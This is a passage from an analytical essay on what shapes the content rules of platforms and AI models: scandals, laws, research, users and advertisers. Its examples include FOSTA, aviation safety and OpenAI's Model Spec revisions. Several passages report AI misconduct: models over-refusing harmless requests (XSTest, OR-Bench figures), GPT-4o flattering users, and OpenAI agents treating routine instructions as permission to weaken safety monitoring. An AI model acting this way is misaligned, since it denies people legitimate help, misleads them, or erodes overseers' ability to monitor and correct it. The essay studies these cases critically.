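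Nearly all of this research measures speech. The best evidence on whether reducing hate speech also reduces injuries comes from Germany, where a 2017 law made large platforms remove illegal posts quickly or risk fines. McRae cites research by Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz which found that the law reduced both hate speech online and violence offline.

### The law that followed Backpage

In the United States, a scandal over sex trafficking led Congress to change what websites could safely publish. Backpage was the country's largest site for advertising commercial sex, and some of those advertised were children. In January 2017, Senate investigators reported that the company had edited advertisements to remove words suggesting that the person advertised was a child. A documentary about trafficked girls and their families came out a month later.

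Congress responded with FOSTA, a law that took effect in April 2018. American websites are generally not liable for what their users post. FOSTA removed part of that protection and made it a crime to run a site with the intent of promoting prostitution, with up to 25 years in prison for the worst cases. Its supporters said it would give police the tools to go after such sites, according to Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021).

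Companies acted before anyone was prosecuted. Craigslist closed its whole personals section, including dating ads, within days of the Senate vote. Reddit banned offers of paid sex and shut several forums where sex workers talked to one another.

Federal authorities used older statutes to seize Backpage, the site that caused the scandal, five days before FOSTA became law. Three years later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence in only one case. No victim had received restitution or damages under the new provision, and a court had dismissed the only civil suit. Prosecutors said that the law was still new and that other charges worked well enough. Between 2014 and 2020, they had brought at least 11 cases against people who ran such sites.

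The law may have deterred some people even though it had led to only one prosecution. But GAO also found that investigations had become harder, because many sites had moved abroad, beyond the easy reach of American courts, and buyers and sellers had scattered across many platforms, including ordinary social media. Police looking for a missing girl now had to search dozens of sites instead of one large one.

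Much of the harm fell on adults who sold sex by choice. *The illegal market for sex in the United States*, a review of economic research, explains that they had used websites to check clients and warn each other about dangerous ones. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* cites studies suggesting that the law probably put sex workers at greater risk, because some lost those sites and had to work on the street.

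It is unclear how much of this FOSTA caused, because the seizure of Backpage would have scattered the market anyway. The two events came less than a week apart and affected the whole country, so there is no unaffected group to compare against. GAO counted prosecutions and websites, not victims, and nobody had a reliable count of trafficked people from before 2018. The law may have prevented some trafficking, but its supporters can't show that it did, and its harms are easier to document than its benefits.

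### How often do AI models refuse harmless requests?

For AI products, the most common drawback of a hasty rule is over-refusal, as with Microsoft's Zo and its blocked topics. Researchers test for it with harmless requests that look dangerous. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 of these for *XSTest* (2023), such as "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program. They added 200 unsafe requests because a model that refuses nothing would get a perfect score on the first set alone. Meta's Llama 2, released that year, fully refused 38% of the harmless requests.

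Cui and colleagues built a much larger test, *OR-Bench* (2024), with 80,000 borderline requests, and ran 32 models on it. Models that refused more of the harmful requests usually refused more of the harmless ones too. This would fit with companies mostly adjusting how cautious a model is, without making it much better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

The trade-off has since eased. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model had refused about 0.07% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.45% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, released three months earlier. These figures aren't comparable with Llama's 38%, because *XSTest* deliberately uses requests that models are likely to refuse by mistake. Even at a rate of 0.07%, a chatbot that received ten million harmless requests on sensitive subjects in a day would mistakenly refuse 7,000 of them.

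OpenAI changed its training method with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models were trained to answer or refuse depending on whether the request seemed acceptable. With the newer method, training evaluates the answer instead. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to light a firework can get the general principle without a recipe, whether the person is a student or a bomber. A model trained this way relies less on guessing the user's motives, and the user loses less when it guesses wrong.

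None of these tests shows whether a scandal made a model refuse more, because they compare different models, not the same product before and after an event. Researchers can no longer test the two most likely cases of this, Zo and Gemini's image generation in February 2024.

OpenAI's October 2026 limits on what ChatGPT says about past mass attacks offered a better opportunity. A researcher could ask the model the same few hundred questions before and after the change, using the kind that history teachers and novelists ask, plus questions on unrelated subjects as a comparison. The first round has to be done before the change, because outsiders usually can't question the old version once a company replaces a model or rewrites its instructions.

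Even a careful count of refusals would not be enough to judge whether the rule was worth having. Frustrating fifty novelists may be justified if it prevents one attack, but it may be pointless if the attacker could find the same details in a library. OpenAI's promised Community Safety Report would be more useful if it showed how many people a rule turned away alongside the harm the rule was meant to stop.

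### Promises that lapsed

A rule can't reduce harm for long if the company stops applying it. Issue One, an American group that campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, keeps a list of pledges it considers broken. The list, *Big Tech's Broken Promises*, last updated in October 2025, includes several that companies made during a scandal.

In late 2017, while Congress was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, Twitter announced a centre where anyone could see who was advertising on the site. It quietly shut the centre down in January 2021, after the investigations had ended, saying that it no longer served its original purpose. Researchers who tracked political advertising lost a source they had relied on.

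In March 2019, less than two weeks after the Christchurch attack, Facebook also promised that people who searched for terms linked to white supremacy would see a link to organisations that help members leave hate groups. In 2023 the Anti-Defamation League searched for 130 known hate groups and got a warning or a link for only 20 of them. Nobody seems to have run the same searches in 2019, so it is hard to tell whether the feature got worse or never worked well.

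Other entries are less convincing. Many compare a general policy, such as a ban on hate speech, with a few posts that broke it. On a site with billions of posts, people will break every rule, and finding some violations doesn't mean the company abandoned the rule. The list also wrongly puts the Christchurch attack in 2018 and the Russian interference in the 2020 election.

More importantly, Issue One's tracker lists only broken promises, so it can't show what share of promises companies break. It is still good evidence that some concessions fade along with the attention that produced them, as Ananny and Gillespie warned. A fairer record would include every promise, written down on the day the company made it with a way to check it, and checked after one year and after five.

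### Why accidents teach aviation more

Airlines also write rules after disasters, and flying has become very safe, so reacting to events can't be the whole problem. What happens between the event and the rule matters more.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn TWA's.

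In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting system to close that gap. Pilots and controllers send accounts of their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and circulates the lessons. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for honest errors reported within ten days. This gives people a reason to report near misses that newspapers would otherwise not hear about.

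When a crash occurs, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings and recommendations. It doesn't write the safety rules, so it has no past decisions of its own to defend. Few similar arrangements exist for content rules.

| What helps | In American aviation | For content rules |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation | The safety board can demand recordings, wreckage and company records | The company usually explains its own failure, as xAI did with Grok; lawsuits can reveal more but often end in a settlement |
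| Reports of near misses | NASA collects them in confidence | Public databases depend mostly on news stories |
| A known amount of activity | Flights and flying hours, from which anyone can work out a rate | Companies hold the data and choose which rates to publish |
| An estimate of costs | The regulator must weigh costs and benefits before a major rule | Companies seldom say how much harmless material a new rule will block |

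Aviation also has rules written after scandals, and even after a good investigation, a rule can fit the accident badly. In February 2009 a regional airliner operated by Colgan Air crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. The safety board concluded that the captain had responded wrongly to a warning that the plane was about to stall. The victims' families campaigned for better-qualified pilots, and the following year Congress passed a law that generally requires airline co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from 250. Both pilots on the Colgan flight had well over 1,500 hours. People still argue over whether the rule has made flying safer or has mainly made pilots scarcer. They have a published account of what went wrong in the cockpit to argue from, but the public has no such account for most chatbot failures.

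Copying these institutions would help, but it would not make content rules as reliable as flight rules. People disagree more about whether a post on immigration is hateful than investigators do about what counts as a crash. Chatbot conversations are also far more private than cockpit recordings. The mountain in Virginia was a fixed hazard, but people who want to post abuse look for a way round each new rule, as the trolls did with Zo. A rule that works in its first month therefore needs testing again a year later.

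## What besides scandal shapes the rules of AI models?

Anthropic adopted some of its strictest rules before any scandal prompted them. Its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what a model can do. One threshold is the ability to give serious help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model must have stronger protections if it reaches a threshold or if Anthropic can't yet show that it is well below one.

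### Rules that follow from tests

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model needed them. It called this a "precautionary and provisional action", as quoted on the page of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic already trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) describes the new protections as a filter and a limit on outbound traffic that makes it harder for a thief to copy the whole model.

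According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started preparing these protections while its best model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model did not need them, but Anthropic expected that one released soon might. The case for acting early is that even a small chance of helping someone kill thousands of people can justify a filter that sometimes inconveniences biologists.

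The policy's weakness is that Anthropic writes it, runs the tests and judges the results. Critics complained that Anthropic had also changed an earlier commitment. A company can change a promise to itself more easily than it can change a law, and few people outside the field would notice.

In April 2026 Anthropic went further and restricted a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Only selected organisations received it, so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding those flaws. The evidence therefore supports the restriction, but less strongly than "leap" suggests.

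Anthropic also had a commercial reason to stress the danger, since describing a model as too powerful to sell attracts publicity. But it did give up general sales for about two months. In June it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Epoch AI published its review that month, too late to influence the original decision.

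Routine monitoring can also prompt a change. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated tools had detected more content that might break the rules. OpenAI reported the withdrawal in one sentence of its *Model Release Notes*. The episode might have become a scandal if the company had waited for users to publish the bad replies.

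### Principles without an incident

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced that from 12 November it would ban users from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. It had acted on the same uncertainty in August 2025, when it let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations.

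Neither measured harm nor scandal explains this rule, because nobody knows how to measure whether a model suffers, and the controversy came after the rule. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious, and he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot (2026). He thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. That objection applies more to how Anthropic trains Claude than to a ban on what users do. The ban also barely affects ordinary users, which makes it easier to defend despite the uncertainty about whether models suffer.

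Companies can time rule changes to an election without waiting for an incident, because the date is known in advance. Anthropic, for example, tightened its election rules before the American midterms of November 2026. Earlier scandals may still have influenced that decision, since technology companies remember the scrutiny Facebook faced from the press and Congress after 2016.

### What users want

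Users push mostly for looser rules. In its first Model Spec, in 2024, OpenAI told its models not to produce material unsuitable for work or try to change anyone's mind, according to the company's *Introducing the Model Spec*. In February 2025 it published a rewrite that embraced "intellectual freedom" and let models discuss any idea as long as they didn't cause significant harm.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes the rewrite to feedback on the first version, research and experience with real users. The company had also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and examples of the model's behaviour, though it admitted that the studies did not yet represent a broad range of views. Politics may also have contributed, since Donald Trump, whose allies accused technology companies of censorship, had taken office three weeks earlier. The Model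 Spec grew from about ten pages to 63, according to Techyes' *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*. Rules that permit a subject up to some limit take more space than flat bans because they have to explain where the limit is.

OpenAI loosened its image rules the next month, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who led its work on model behaviour, said the company was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower aim of preventing real-world harm. Users could now make pictures of public figures, unless those figures opted out, and could include hateful symbols such as swastikas in educational or neutral settings. They could also ask for edits that OpenAI had previously refused as offensive, such as making a person look heavier.

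Jang argued that employees of an AI company should not decide what everyone else may create. She also thought that people who write rules can easily imagine what might go wrong but find it hard to imagine the good that a refusal prevents. This helps explain why over-refusal lasts, since people who get a useless refusal usually give up and go elsewhere, and reporters don't cover it.

She did not give competition as a reason, but OpenAI faced it. Grok had been drawing politicians with few restrictions since August 2024, so OpenAI's refusals no longer kept such pictures off the internet. Looser rules carry their own risk, as Grok's altered photographs of women later showed.

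### Laws that tell a model what to say

A few governments now specify model behaviour directly. The American order on "woke AI" and the laws on companion chatbots do so for some products, but China's rules go much further. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing anything that incites people to overthrow the state.

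A Chinese technical document from February 2024 set numerical targets for refusals. A company must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. It must keep another 500 that the model should answer, some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A national standard that builds on this document took effect in November 2025.

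These requirements serve political control and were not designed to track measured harm. But they limit over-refusal, which the rules written after Tay and Gemini did not. A company that blocked every mention of politics would fail the second test. Developers can still train a model to pass a particular bank of questions, so a good score doesn't show how the model will handle others.

In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work.

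### Counting the changes to OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes notes on its revisions of the Model Spec, so readers can check how many changes followed a scandal. Five revisions between September 2025 and October 2026 are described in enough detail to sort their changes this way. For the last of them, Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces OpenAI's summary, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds detail. Together the notes name about 25 substantive changes, excluding copy edits, the new name for the model ("GPT" instead of "the assistant") and the February 2025 rewrite, which replaced too much at once to count item by item.

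| Stated or evident trigger | Changes | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 3 | Delusions and mania; users' real-world ties; principles for under-18s |
| Law | 0 | |
| Research | 2 | A new style of refusal; edits based on a study of public opinion |
| New product or more capable model | 9 | Agents' scope of autonomy; side effects (added, later revised); context and memory; human oversight; human agency; social norms; the five values; removal of advice for older models |
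| Clarification, or no visible trigger | 11 | The "Root" authority level; "No other objectives"; mistaken or quoted instructions; OpenAI's goals; default personality; confidential instructions; tool outputs; relationships with teenagers; false premises; capabilities and limits; removal of style guidance |

Incidents account for three of the 25 changes, or 12%. Splitting or merging the items differently would change that figure slightly, and several items could belong in another row.

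| Doubtful case | Counted as | Could also be |
|---|---|---|
| Default personality, September 2025 | Clarification | Incident, because GPT-4o's flattery had embarrassed OpenAI that April |
| Real-world ties, October 2025 | Incident | Research, because OpenAI had studied emotional reliance earlier that year |
| Principles for under-18s, December 2025 | Incident | Law or product |
| Relationships with teenagers, August 2026 | Clarification | Incident or law |
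| Oversight and side effects, October 2026 (two changes) | More capable model | Incident, because OpenAI's agents had misbehaved |

Incidents would explain one of the 25 changes (4%) if none of the doubtful cases were attributed to them, and seven (28%) if all of them were.

OpenAI's principles for under-18s are better classed as a response to an incident than as a response to new technology. They came less than four months after the Raine family sued, while lawmakers were pressing the company, and teenagers had already used ChatGPT for years. OpenAI explains them differently. Its account of how it updates the Model Spec lists them beside rules for autonomous agents, as an example of keeping up with new capabilities and products.

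It is harder to tell whether scandal shaped the oversight rules, which require the model to accept correction and not evade monitoring or shutdown (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that the revision was needed because models were getting smarter and taking more consequential actions. But ABC News reported that nine days before the revision, OpenAI had described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI could not have rewritten the whole document in nine days, but its staff must have known about the cases before the public did.

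The wording gives mixed evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had demoted its rule on side effects, which nobody could override before, so that users now can. Companies rarely loosen a rule in response to an embarrassment of this kind. But in the same revision, OpenAI told the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a test, as someone worried about reckless agents would.

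### What the count misses

The 12% figure gives a new section on children the same weight as a note about quoted text. Scandals account for much more of the guidance on vulnerable users. Four of the 25 changes concern teenagers or users' mental health, and three of those four are in the incident row.

The Spec is also only one layer of rules. Parental controls, age prediction and the threshold for calling the police are part of the product or the company's procedures, and they followed the lawsuits and Tumbler Ridge more closely than most of the Spec did. A count of every OpenAI rule would probably trace a larger share to scandals. It would also trace some to law, rather than none. A new law can take effect without changing the Spec's text, because OpenAI can meet a legal duty by adding a notice to the product, and because the 2024 Spec already required models to comply with applicable laws.

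A company may also write a rule to avoid a future scandal. OpenAI (2025) included protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among the goals behind the October 2025 version. A rule written for that purpose would appear in the table as a clarification or a response to a new product. Counting incidents can't detect this motive, so the count tests only the narrower claim that particular scandals cause particular changes.

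### How AI companies differ from platforms

An AI company has a harder time denying responsibility for offensive content than a social platform, which can truthfully say that a user wrote the post. When Grok praised Hitler, xAI could blame the model's instructions or the people who provoked it, but its own model had produced the words. An AI company also has more power to fix the problem. Facebook had to find 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch video one at a time, while an AI company can change its model to stop it from producing a certain kind of reply for nearly everyone.

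A faulty update has the same reach, affecting every user of the model at once, whereas a moderator who misreads a rule makes a few hundred bad decisions. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced the thinking time of one version of GPT-5.2 and did not restore it until 4 February. Companies can also give different groups different models. In October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans but left the main model on its Plus and Pro plans unchanged, so a reporter using Plus or Pro might have missed the improvement.

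Tay's tweets and the posts on r/jailbait were public, but most chatbot conversations are private. Outsiders learn about harmful ones from the few users who publish them, reporters who test the chatbot, lawsuits and leaks. Exchanges that look shocking in print are more likely to come out this way than gradual harms, such as a user slowly withdrawing from friends over six months, which produce no single message worth quoting.

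AI companies have a large advantage over social platforms because they can test a model before the public uses it. Facebook can't know what its users will post next week, but OpenAI can put thousands of questions to a model and read the answers. OpenAI has published a set of such tests, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents as a way to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. Newer models score better, although part of the gain comes from judging older models by rules written after their release.

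Testing is much worse at finding rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply once in every 10,000 conversations, and the company tests it on 1,000 similar ones. The chance that the test turns up no dangerous reply at all is

**0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%**

A model that gives a dangerous reply in one of every 10,000 conversations will give 10,000 such replies a day if the public has 100 million conversations a day with it. The company would need about 30,000 test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Testers improve those odds by asking difficult questions, but only for the kinds of trouble they have thought of. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, some of its testers felt that something was slightly off. The company had no test for flattery among those it used to approve a release, and it went ahead.

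### Who can press AI companies now?

Plaintiffs have the most direct power over AI companies, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that no reporter could get. But a plaintiff needs an identifiable victim. The lawsuits so far concern deaths and other grave injuries, and nobody is likely to sue over a thousand needless refusals.

Governments can put pressure on AI companies by threatening new laws, as Canada's ministers did after Tumbler Ridge, and also as customers. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that fire without human control. The department then labelled the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. In this case the pressure came before the scandal, because the dispute that reached the press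 was already about a rule.

Ordinary business customers have less need to fight over the rules. A bank that doesn't want its chatbot to discuss politics can instruct it not to, because the Model Spec lets developers override many of its defaults. OpenAI said in the October 2025 version that it trusted competition to punish developers who restricted their users too much. A business customer is therefore more likely to complain about unreliable answers or needless refusals, and it can move to a rival if they aren't fixed. That gives AI companies, unlike platforms with no paying users, a steady reason to loosen their rules.

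Advertisers are the newest group to influence the rules. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also said it would keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics. YouTube adopted similar rules only after hundreds of brands had left in a boycott, and OpenAI seems to have learned from that without facing a boycott itself. Also in February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads.

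An advertiser boycott of ChatGPT would probably be weaker than the one YouTube faced. Reporters can't browse other people's chats for ads beside embarrassing content, though they can type in a dreadful question themselves and screenshot any ad that appears. OpenAI also sells subscriptions and business access, so it could survive without advertisers for a while. Advertisers could also ask OpenAI to move an ad without asking it to change ChatGPT's answer.

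The greater danger is that advertising gives OpenAI a financial incentive to prolong conversations. By OpenAI's own account, its safety training has been weakest in long conversations. In September 2025, five months before the ads began, the company added a "No other objectives" section to the Model Spec, committing it to optimise replies for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. Outsiders can't check that promise by reading individual replies. They would need to know what OpenAI rewards in training and whether conversations grew longer after the ads began, and only OpenAI has those records.
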